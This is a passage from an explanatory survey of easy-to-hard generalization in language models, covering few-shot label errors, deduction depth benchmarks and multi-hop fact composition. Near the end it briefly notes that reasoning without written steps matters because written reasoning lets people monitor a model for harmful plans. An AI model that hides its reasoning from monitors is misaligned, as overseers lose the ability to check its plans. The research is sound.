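These sensitivities can be used to estimate roughly when reliable easy examples are better than hard ones. Suppose that 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones have wrong answers. At a sensitivity of 0.31, the extra errors in the hard examples lower the score by 3.1 points. Min and colleagues' results suggest a much lower sensitivity for multiple-choice questions. If each question has four options, random labels are wrong three quarters of the time, so a loss of 1.7 points implies a sensitivity of about 0.02. The extra errors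 would then lower the score by about 0.2 points.

The table shows the advantage that hard examples had over easy ones for Llama 2 70B when every label was correct, minus these losses. A negative number means that easy examples would be better.

| Dataset | Advantage of hard examples, all labels correct | With extra errors, low sensitivity | With extra errors, high sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 points | −0.1 | −3.0 |
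| StrategyQA | 2.1 points | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | 4.5 points | 4.3 | 1.4 |

On MMLU, hard examples have so little advantage that almost any extra errors would cancel it. On GSM8K, they keep their advantage in both cases. The estimate is crude because the sensitivities come from other models and tasks. A wrong answer on GSM8K also comes with a faulty worked solution, which could do more harm than a wrong letter on MMLU.

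Another reason real errors may be more harmful than random ones is that people who label hard questions tend to fall for the same tempting answers. A prompt full of those answers could teach the model to prefer them, while random labels don't point consistently to any wrong rule. The hate speech result shows how much a consistent error can change a model's answers.

### Random and self-generated labels with newer models

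Researchers have since used random labels as a baseline for methods that need no human labels. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested base models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The models had to judge whether a proposed answer, such as a solution to a GSM8K problem, was true or false.

On the three main datasets, examples with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Correct labels helped more on some tasks than on others. When the models judged which of two replies to a user was better, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with correct examples. On GSM8K, accuracy was at most about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

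They also tried a method called bootstrapping, in which the model produces the labels for its own prompts:

1. The model answers a set of questions with no examples.
2. The experimenter puts eight of those questions in a prompt, labelled with the model's answers, and the model answers new questions.
3. These newer answers become the labels in a prompt with 128 examples, which the model uses on the test questions.

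Requiring the labels to be logically consistent improved them. For example, two different answers to the same arithmetic problem couldn't both count as true. With this rule, bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. The upper figures may be too high because on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rule used information from the true answers.

In a variant that resembles easy-to-hard supervision, Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the answers the model was most confident about, so that it would label the easy questions first and use them to label harder ones. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference on the other two datasets. After further rounds, this selection was not much better than choosing answers at random.

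Bootstrapping can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside random labels and several kinds of probe in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they added a line to GSM8K prompts claiming that a professor had given a particular answer, which was right or wrong at random, most methods lost more than ten points. When they mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer, bootstrapped prompts led the model to classify every politically liberal answer as correct. A developer whose experts can't check the hard questions might not notice this failure.

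### Whether newer models still need examples

The Llama 3.1 results show that examples can still help a base model. Four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. But the benefit was small where the model already did well without examples. On a fourth dataset, in which the model guesses whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, and many correctly labeled examples raised it only to about 78%. Examples with random labels lowered it well below the zero-shot score.

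Instruction-tuned models probably have less to gain, since they usually write out their reasoning without being shown how. The Llama 3.1 experiments don't test this, because they used base models.

### Choosing examples and checking the choice

For questions with short answers and no written reasoning, easy examples with reliable labels are the sensible default. They barely lower accuracy on ARC and MMLU, and they avoid the risk of consistent errors. For problems that need long solutions, a few hard examples are probably worth including if someone has checked the solutions.

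That checking is more practical for a prompt than for fine-tuning, because a developer can ask three specialists to review each of eight hard labels but not each of 10,000. If the developer can't get even eight reliable solutions, the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest using easy problems whose solutions list the subproblems first.

A developer who has some hard questions with trusted answers can easily test which examples to use. The developer can add a fourth condition, hard examples with random answers, to the usual three of no examples, easy examples and hard examples. If no prompt beats zero-shot accuracy, the examples aren't needed. If random answers do as well as the supplied ones and both beat zero-shot, a few labelling errors probably won't matter, although consistent errors still could. Each condition with examples needs several random draws. Even then, a test of 100 questions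 can detect a large drop in accuracy but usually can't separate two good prompts, which tend to differ by only a few points.

A developer who has no trusted answers to hard questions can run the test at a lower level of difficulty. For example, before using high-school examples for college questions, they could check how well eighth-grade examples work on high-school questions. Good results would be encouraging, but going from high school to college might still be harder.

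## Deductions longer than those in training

In synthetic deduction problems, as in the iGSM arithmetic described earlier, the experimenter can set the difficulty exactly. A program writes a passage of facts and rules in plain sentences, and a question whose answer takes a chosen number of rule applications, called its depth. Experimenters train a model on questions up to a certain depth and test it on deeper ones. The passage contains every fact and rule needed for the answer, so the model can't fail because it doesn't know a fact, as it can when it has to chain facts from memory.

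Take an invented passage: "Mia is cold. Cold people are rough. Rough people are green. Green people are kind. Blue people are round." The model has to judge whether the statement "Mia is kind" is true, which takes three steps:

1. Mia is cold, and cold people are rough, so Mia is rough.
2. Mia is rough, and rough people are green, so Mia is green.
3. Mia is green, and green people are kind, so Mia is kind.

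The sentence about blue people is a distraction. If the passage also says that kind people are young and young people are big, then deducing "Mia is big" takes five steps. The two extra steps work the same way as the first three, and general knowledge doesn't help with any of them because the adjectives aren't connected in the real world.

In a single chain like this one, reasoning depth is the number of steps. When a rule has several conditions, each may need its own proof, so the depth is the length of the longest branch, and the total number of steps can be much larger.

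### Training up to a fixed depth

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, introduced this design with a collection of datasets called RuleTaker. Each passage has up to 16 facts and nine rules, and any statement the passage doesn't prove counts as false. They generated five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with a maximum question depth of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5, and trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each. A depth-0 question only requires finding a stated fact. The model, an encoder, answers true or false without writing any steps.

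The table shows accuracy on test questions of each depth. Guessing would give 50%.

| Deepest training questions | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

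Training up to depth 3 worked almost as well for five-step questions as training on five-step questions themselves, but training up to depth 2 left the model less accurate than guessing. If an untrained model scores 50% by guessing, SGR on five-step questions is about 96% after training to depth 3 and −26% after training to depth 2. A study that divided questions only into easy and hard could have reported either result, depending on which depths it counted as easy.

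The scores far below 50% occur because the model trained only on stated facts learned to answer "false" to anything the passage didn't state outright, while the correct answer to most of the deeper test questions is "true". Clark and colleagues don't establish why three steps were enough. Training on a greater range of lengths may have made a general procedure easier to learn than a separate pattern for each length.

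The model trained to depth 3 was less reliable when the wording changed. On passages that crowdworkers had rewritten in more natural English, it answered 21.7% of three-step questions correctly. Adding rewritten passages to the training data raised this to 96.7%. Training on longer deductions didn't always help on unfamiliar problems. On the largest of four hand-written sets of rules about electrical circuits, accuracy was 97.5% after training to depth 1, 86.0% after depth 3 and 76.7% after depth 5. Most of the errors involved a kind of false statement that was very rare in the training data.

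### Statistical shortcuts

High accuracy on generated problems doesn't prove that a model applies the rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, another encoder, on similar problems of up to six steps. They generated the problems in two ways. In the first, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the second, they decided which statements were true and then chose facts and rules to fit. The logic is the same in both, so a model that had learned it should do equally well on either set.

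After training on the first kind, BERT answered 95.5% of new six-step problems of that kind correctly, but only 57.3% of the second kind. After training on the second kind, it answered only 53.0% of the first kind correctly, even at two steps. Training on both kinds gave high accuracy on both, but accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the method that generated the second kind.

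A model could use the number of rules in the passage as a shortcut. An extra rule can make a statement provable but can never undo a proof, so statements in passages with many rules are more likely to be true. In the first dataset, most statements in passages with more than 40 rules were true, so a model could do better than chance by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues argue that such regularities are inherent in logic problems and too numerous to remove.

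This is a serious objection to RuleTaker because its training and test questions come from the same generator. But a test by Clark and colleagues suggests that their model used more than a count. For statements that were true, they removed one sentence at a time from the passage. When the proof depended on the missing sentence, the model trained to depth 5 correctly changed its answer to "false" 81% of the time, but it still accepted the statement in the remaining cases. When the sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. A model that only counted rules would react the same way in both cases.

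### A whole proof or one step at a time

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, used revised versions of the same datasets to train T5, a text-generating model with 11 billion weights, to write proofs. One version of the model gives its answer before writing any steps, then writes the whole proof.

The other version works in a loop:

1. The model reads the passage and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule.
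2. A program adds this conclusion to the passage as a fact.
3. The process repeats until the model finds nothing more to conclude, and the program checks whether the statement in question is on the list.

Once "Mia is young" is in the passage, proving that Mia is big takes one step. The model never has to do a five-step deduction, however long the chain is.

The table shows the share of proofs that were correct in every detail.

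| Proof depth | Whole proof, trained to depth 3 | Whole proof, trained to depth 5 | One step at a time, trained to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 93.4% | 95.8% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 93.1% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 89.3% | 87.8% |

Writing whole proofs worked slightly better than the loop at depths the model had trained on, but failed badly at greater depths. At depth 5, a whole-proof model trained on shallow proofs scored 62 points lower than one trained on deep proofs. The loop came within 1.5 points of the model trained on deep questions, though it had not trained on any.

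Much of the failure did not show up in true-or-false accuracy. The whole-proof model trained to depth 3 judged 72.9% of the five-step statements correctly but could prove only 27.4% of them. When Tafjord and colleagues asked the model to confirm each step of its proofs separately, only 13.8% of its five-step proofs were both correct and confirmed.

The loop's training may have included deductions deeper than three steps. The questions stopped at depth 3, but some passages in that dataset support conclusions up to seven steps deep, and the loop's training examples came from everything that followed from a passage. Each example was still a single step. The loop is also inefficient because it derives every possible conclusion before looking for the one it needs, and each conclusion makes the passage longer. T5's input is normally limited to 512 tokens, so a large set of rules would not fit.

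### Fixed computation and compounding errors

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must complete the whole deduction in that one pass. Zhang and colleagues proved that with suitable weights, a BERT model with n layers can solve any of their problems of up to n − 2 steps. The first layer processes the passage, and the later layers each apply one round of rules. Zhang and colleagues also built such a model, which solved problems of up to ten steps perfectly, so BERT failed at six steps because of what it had learned, not because it had too few layers. But a long enough deduction will exceed what any fixed number of layers can do in one pass.

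Writing out the steps removes this limit. Each written conclusion becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can apply the same one-step skill repeatedly. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-2, a small early model, did much worse on grade-school arithmetic when they removed the written steps from its training. Giving it extra internal steps instead, with only the final answers as labels, did not help. The model apparently needed examples of the steps as well as enough computation to perform them.

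Errors accumulate in a long chain of deductions. If each step is independently correct with probability p, and a single error makes the result wrong, the chance that an n-step chain gives the right result is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An error rate of 2% per step spoils about a tenth of five-step chains but a third of twenty-step chains. The ProofWriter loop roughly follows the middle row. Its proof accuracy fell from 95.4% at depth 1 to 87.8% at depth 5, a loss of about 2% for each additional step. A developer who tested it only on short proofs would see little sign that it would fail more often on long ones.

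The simple formula ignores the possibility of recovering from an error. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, included it. Let ε be the chance of an error at a step when everything so far is correct, and let c be the highest chance of getting back to the correct result after an error. If sₙ is the probability of being correct after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

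The first term covers chains that were correct and stayed correct, and the second covers chains that went wrong and then recovered. As n grows, the upper limit on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With ε at 2% and c at 0.1%, long chains would be correct less than 5% of the time. Dziri and colleagues think c is usually much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck.

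The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If a model checked its work well enough to recover 18% of the time at each step, the limit would be 90% however long the chain became. Newer reasoning models sometimes correct themselves, so the formula alone can't show that they must fail on long deductions.

### When written steps don't transfer

Dziri and colleagues also ran experiments whose results look very different from those of the ProofWriter loop. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible but no two are next to each other in the list. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

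They trained the model on about 142,000 of these list problems, covering most of the possible lists of up to five small whole numbers. For multiplication they used about 1.8 million examples. Accuracy was high on new problems of the same size but dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on full written solutions didn't help with the larger problems, whether they were deeper (more steps in a row) or wider (more intermediate results to track at once). They also trained on multiplication far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, spending $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them, but saw no improvement on larger problems.

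When Dziri and colleagues examined the written solutions, they found more steps that correctly used a wrong earlier result than steps that were themselves wrong, as compounding errors would produce. But in multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers also had at least one error in the working. The model did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared more often in training. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that it matched familiar pieces instead of following a general method, though the evidence is a correlation.

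The main difference is probably that ProofWriter runs T5 in a loop, giving it a new one-step problem each time while a program keeps track of the results. GPT-3 had to write one long solution, so on a larger problem it had to find its place in a text longer and more complicated than any it had trained on. Multiplication also requires combining many partial results in the right order, while a RuleTaker conclusion is true regardless of when the model derives it. Easy examples are therefore most likely to be enough when a hard problem consists of the same small steps and something outside the model's own writing keeps those steps separate.

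### Choosing which step to take

A deduction step can be valid without helping to prove the goal. Suppose that Mia is cold, all cold people are rough and quiet, and all quiet people are kind. To prove that Mia is kind, the model should conclude that she is quiet. Concluding that she is rough would be equally valid but wouldn't help. The ProofWriter loop avoids this choice by deriving everything, whereas a model that writes a single chain of thought has to choose which conclusion to draw.

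In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) studied this choice with PrOntoQA, a set of questions about invented categories such as "wumpus" that take one, three or five steps to answer. They gave text-davinci-002 eight solved examples in the prompt, then used a program to convert each sentence of its reasoning back into logic and check it.

On five-step questions about invented categories, 93.2% of the model's steps were valid, but its accuracy fell to chance when the rules were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needed. When a proof failed, the model had usually first left the correct path by taking a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. The longer it stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return. The per-step accuracy in the compounding formula must therefore count only steps that are both valid and on the correct path, which makes it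 lower than the share of valid steps.

With real categories and true statements, accuracy didn't drop between three and five steps, because the model could skip steps using facts from its training. Invented categories therefore test deduction better. But the solved examples were as long as the test questions, so the experiment shows that longer proofs are harder but doesn't test whether a model shown only short examples can complete them.

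### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Most of these tests vary the depth of the problems given to a finished model without adding any shallow training examples, so they measure how far the model's existing skill extends rather than how much easy labels contribute.

*Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) tested models on *LogicTree*, a set of deduction problems of varying depth. DeepSeek-R1 solved 85% of the shallowest problems but 7% of those at depth 8, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 66% to zero. A model of only 7 billion parameters, trained on this kind of problem with reinforcement learning, solved 31% at the greatest depth.

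Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, studied how well models choose the next step. They measured lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell which first step leads to the goal. In the example of Mia above, the lookahead is two. On an older test of finding paths through networks, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%, but the average lookahead was less than two. On new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. Models also failed on long chains that offered no choice of step, so poor planning can't be the only cause. Most of the real networks and proofs that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined were simple enough for the models, but a minority were far too complex.

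The most detailed recent results come from Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. They wrote the facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and tested eight models on 200 problems at each even-numbered depth up to 22. Half of the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%. All the models did almost perfectly on shallow problems, but several scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12 and then declined sharply. GPT-5.5 did well up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20.

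That 67% matches the figure for twenty steps at 98% accuracy, but it doesn't imply 98% accuracy per step. With two possible answers, a model that solved 34% of the problems and guessed the rest would also score 67%. A problem of depth 20 also takes far more than twenty steps, because the proofs branch. A typical proof uses about 1,800 rules and 4,900 facts. The number of rules roughly doubles between depths 14 and 16, which may be why Opus 4.7 declined so suddenly there.

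The models may not have attempted all of these steps. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 20, that is less than 11 tokens per rule, hardly enough to copy the rules out. As the problems got deeper, most models answered more often that the statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements but identified the missing fact in only 34 cases, according to an automated analysis that the researchers partly checked by hand.

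Deeper problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs. Accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, although the text stayed at about 2,600 tokens. Length mattered too, since the same models scored 99.1% at depth 0 when the program was short. But the shallow questions about long programs also came with many irrelevant rules, so distraction may explain part of that difference.

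*HyperLogic* (2026) tested seven models on difficult logic problems in Chinese. The most accurate were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the successors to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the best score was 77.6%. GLM-5.3 typically wrote more than twice as much reasoning as either of them but was less accurate, so longer reasoning alone doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The results aren't broken down by depth, so they don't show whether the newer models handle longer deductions.

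When the rules are as exact as those in the Prolog test, a developer can use an ordinary Prolog interpreter for the deduction instead of the model. The interpreter solved even the largest problems in about half a second. The model would only have to translate the text into facts and rules, one sentence at a time, and short passages could provide labelled examples of this translation.

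## Questions that chain several facts

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two facts, that the performer is John Lennon and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each fact is one hop, so this is a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the starting point of the second. Tests of easy-to-hard generalization can use single-hop questions as the easy ones and questions with more hops as the hard ones.

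In a reading test, the prompt includes passages that state the facts, as in the deduction problems above. In a recall test, the prompt contains only the question, and the model must have learned the facts in training. In either test, the model may be allowed to write the intermediate answer, "John Lennon", before its final answer, or it may have to give the final answer immediately. Training on single facts helps a lot with two-hop questions if the model is allowed to write out the steps, but usually fails if it isn't.

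### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. If a model answers both single-hop questions correctly for 80 out of 100 two-hop questions, but gets only 48 of those 80 two-hop questions right, the gap is 32/80, or 40%.

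*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early findings as a considerable gap that did not shrink as models grew. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap was often smaller in larger models, but not always. On four tasks with 100 examples each, the gap was 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights and 39% for the one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion weights to 49% at 32 billion. But Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 and 405 billion weights, even though the largest model was also instruction-tuned.

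Different models' gaps are hard to compare because each is measured on a different set of questions. A large model knows more obscure facts, so its set includes combinations that a small model's set leaves out. If obscure facts are harder to combine, the large model could have the same gap as the small one even if it is better at combining the facts that both know.

Reasoning models had smaller gaps. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

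*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly on the first phrasing. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, so the model had apparently completed the first hop but not the second.

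A model may answer correctly without combining two facts. Many web pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could have memorised the connection. To rule this out, researchers invent facts and control how a model learns them.

### Training a small model on invented facts

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and linked each to 20 others through relations such as "wife" or "birthplace", which gave 40,000 single facts. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on all of these facts and on about 274,000 two-hop questions with their answers. Each question combined two facts, but none used a set-aside 5% of the facts. The model had to answer every question immediately.

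One test used new two-hop questions about the 95% of facts that the model had already trained on in other combinations. The other used two-hop questions about the remaining 5%, which the model had trained on only as single facts.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but by then its accuracy on the first test had not exceeded 9.2%. Training it for about 50 times as long brought accuracy close to 100%. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On the second test, accuracy was still zero after 2 million updates.

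Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. Memorising everything would take about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 274,000 combinations). A general method for combining facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, and training eventually tends to produce the more compact solution. The general method appeared sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 per fact instead of about seven, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data.

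The need for two copies also explains the failure on the second test. Wang and colleagues found that the trained model's lower layers looked up the first fact and its upper layers looked up the second. Such a model runs its layers in order and can't go back, so the second fact has to be available in the upper layers. Training puts a copy there only if the fact has served as the second hop of some training question, and none of the facts in the 5% had.

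*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more precisely by mixing the two kinds of fact in one question. In the table, "practised" means that the fact came from the group used in two-hop training questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Success after long training |
| Seen only as a single fact | Practised | Improvement, but later in training |
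| Practised | Seen only as a single fact | Failure |
| Seen only as a single fact | Seen only as a single fact | Failure |

The second fact is the obstacle because single-hop training never requires the upper layers to look up a fact. The lower layers find the answer to a single-hop question, and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up another fact about the bridge entity.

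### Teaching new facts to a large language model

A small model trained on invented symbols may not behave like a large one trained on ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts in plain English. Two of the facts were that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born.

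The researchers made 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. The training data had 30 paraphrases of each training question, to help the models learn the fact rather than one wording of it.

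All four models learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop test when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then changed how they presented the facts to Llama 3 8B.

| How the model met the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
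| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, together in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% |

In the last setting, for instance, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language. It then had to name the language's creator, which it might already know. It knew about 65% of these second facts. If all its correct two-hop answers involved facts it knew, it combined them with the newly learned facts about 31% of the time, a compositionality gap of roughly 69%. That is a poor score, but the model must sometimes have combined the two facts, because no memorised sentence could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator.

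Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one familiar fact made such a difference. The table from the small-model experiment may explain why. Neither fact about Russ and Hay had appeared in a two-hop training question, which matches the last row. The facts about Scala came from pretraining, which probably gave the model practice at using them as second hops, so this setting resembles the second row. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when the first fact is familiar and the second is invented. Balesni and colleagues didn't test that order. They concluded that either fact can be the familiar one, but their result better supports the narrower claim that the model succeeds when the second fact is familiar.

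Other recent work also suggests that practice combining facts matters. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on a population of 100,000 people, asking for details such as the birthday of someone's friend. In most settings, the models rarely gave the right birthday for a held-out group, even when they could name the friend and separately state the friend's birthday.

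### Two hops within the prompt

Putting both facts in the prompt removes the need for recall, but a model that answers immediately may still pick the wrong facts. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting statements. They then trained a three-layer model on such problems, and it guessed for a long time before abruptly reaching 100% accuracy.

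*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The whole prompt is seven short sentences, yet no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. But Balesni and colleagues got above-chance answers from Llama 3 8B with ten irrelevant pairs of facts in the prompt, so the difficulty varies by model and format.

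### Why writing the bridge entity helps

Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it only has to answer where Hay was born, which is a question it has trained on. As with written deductions, the new text passes through all the layers again, so the model can look up the second fact in whichever layers hold it.

Without written steps, "Hay" exists only as activations inside the model. Training on the first fact shaped those activations to produce the word "Hay", not to start another lookup. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, so that the facts were in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers of their small model on single facts presented as activations instead of words. Accuracy on the combinations it had failed rose substantially,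 without training on any more two-hop questions.

The model still has to know to write out the steps. When Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on single facts alone, it learned them as well as it did from the full training set, which also included worked examples. But it did much worse on two-hop questions, even when told to work step by step. The worked examples were about other people, so they couldn't have supplied the missing facts. They must have taught the model, or reminded it, how to go from one fact to the next.

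Some researchers try to get the benefit of written reasoning steps without having the model write them. Balesni and colleagues rewarded Llama 3 8B for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer, but this worked only on the training questions. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), which also trains a model's hidden intermediate states, reports accuracy similar to chain of thought on a two-hop test. The earlier failure may therefore be due to the particular training method. Balesni and colleagues care whether models can reason without written steps because a model that must write down its reasoning is easier to monitor for harmful plans.

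### How datasets count hops

Real questions rarely come with a reliable hop count, and a model can often skip a hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but only one person in the accompanying passages is known for a satirical novel, so the model can answer without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

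Such shortcuts matter most for long chains. A model that answers each hop correctly 80% of the time gets all four hops of a question right only 41% of the time. A shortcut that finds the final answer from the last hop alone might work half the time, however many hops come before it. The model would then score higher by ignoring most of the question, and the test would not measure four-hop reasoning.

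Trivedi and colleagues built their dataset, also called MuSiQue, from existing single-hop questions to prevent this. The process had five main steps:

1. They found pairs of questions in which the answer to the first appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
2. They removed the bridge entity from the second question and discarded pairs for which trained models could still find the answer. They also discarded pairs whose first question the models could answer without its passage.
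3. They joined the remaining pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four hops.
4. They made sure that no single-hop question, answer or supporting passage from the training set reappeared in the test set, and added misleading passages to bring each question's total to 20.
5. Crowdworkers rewrote each set of linked questions as one natural question.

The question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires chaining three facts. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

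Trivedi and colleagues made versions of the dataset without these precautions to see how much they mattered. The table shows F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words in a model's answer match the correct answer. One model read everything, one had to answer from a single passage, and one never saw the question.

| Version of MuSiQue | Reads everything | One passage only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
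| As released | 42.3 | 32.0 | 3.4 |
| Without the filter in step 2 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| With an ordinary random split into training and test sets | 87.3 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

With a random split, a model scored 69.5 without being given the question. Researchers studying hop counts on such a dataset could easily mistake memorised answers for generalization. The released version still has shortcuts, since a model can score 32 using only one passage.

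StrategyQA questions are difficult in another way because their hops are unstated. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the dataset, contrasts its title question with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" Both need the same facts, but only the second makes clear which facts to compare. Annotators broke each question into steps, about 2.9 on average according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), and attached evidence from Wikipedia.

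A model that misses a reasoning step can still guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, which is another reason to be cautious about the 72% SGR that Hase and colleagues measured on StrategyQA.

### From fewer hops to more

In MuSiQue, a model trained only on single-hop questions did about as well on multi-hop questions as a model trained on them directly, but it needed a second model to split each question into single-hop ones. Trivedi and colleagues trained this splitting model on multi-hop questions with their correct breakdowns. The best version of the two-model system scored 49.8 on the validation questions and 49.0 on the test questions, compared with 47.3 and 52.3 for a similar model trained to answer the multi-hop questions directly.

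The split-up approach's score fell from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions. Compounding errors would produce a decline of roughly this size. The model that read everything at once scored about 42 at all three lengths. It did better than the split-up approach on four-hop questions, but a shortcut to the last hop would also produce such a flat score.

Models that answer without writing out intermediate steps need much more training data to handle longer chains of facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions that chain two, three or four invented facts. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Training on shorter chains first reduced the extra data needed but didn't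 eliminate it.

A looped model may avoid part of this problem. It passes its activations through the same layers several times, so a fact stored once is available at every hop. Zhang and colleagues found that looping solved all four kinds of combination in their table. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether looping also works on chains longer than those in training. They trained looped models on chains of up to 12 invented facts. A model trained with six loops could handle chains of up to 14 hops, and one trained with eight loops could handle up to 19.

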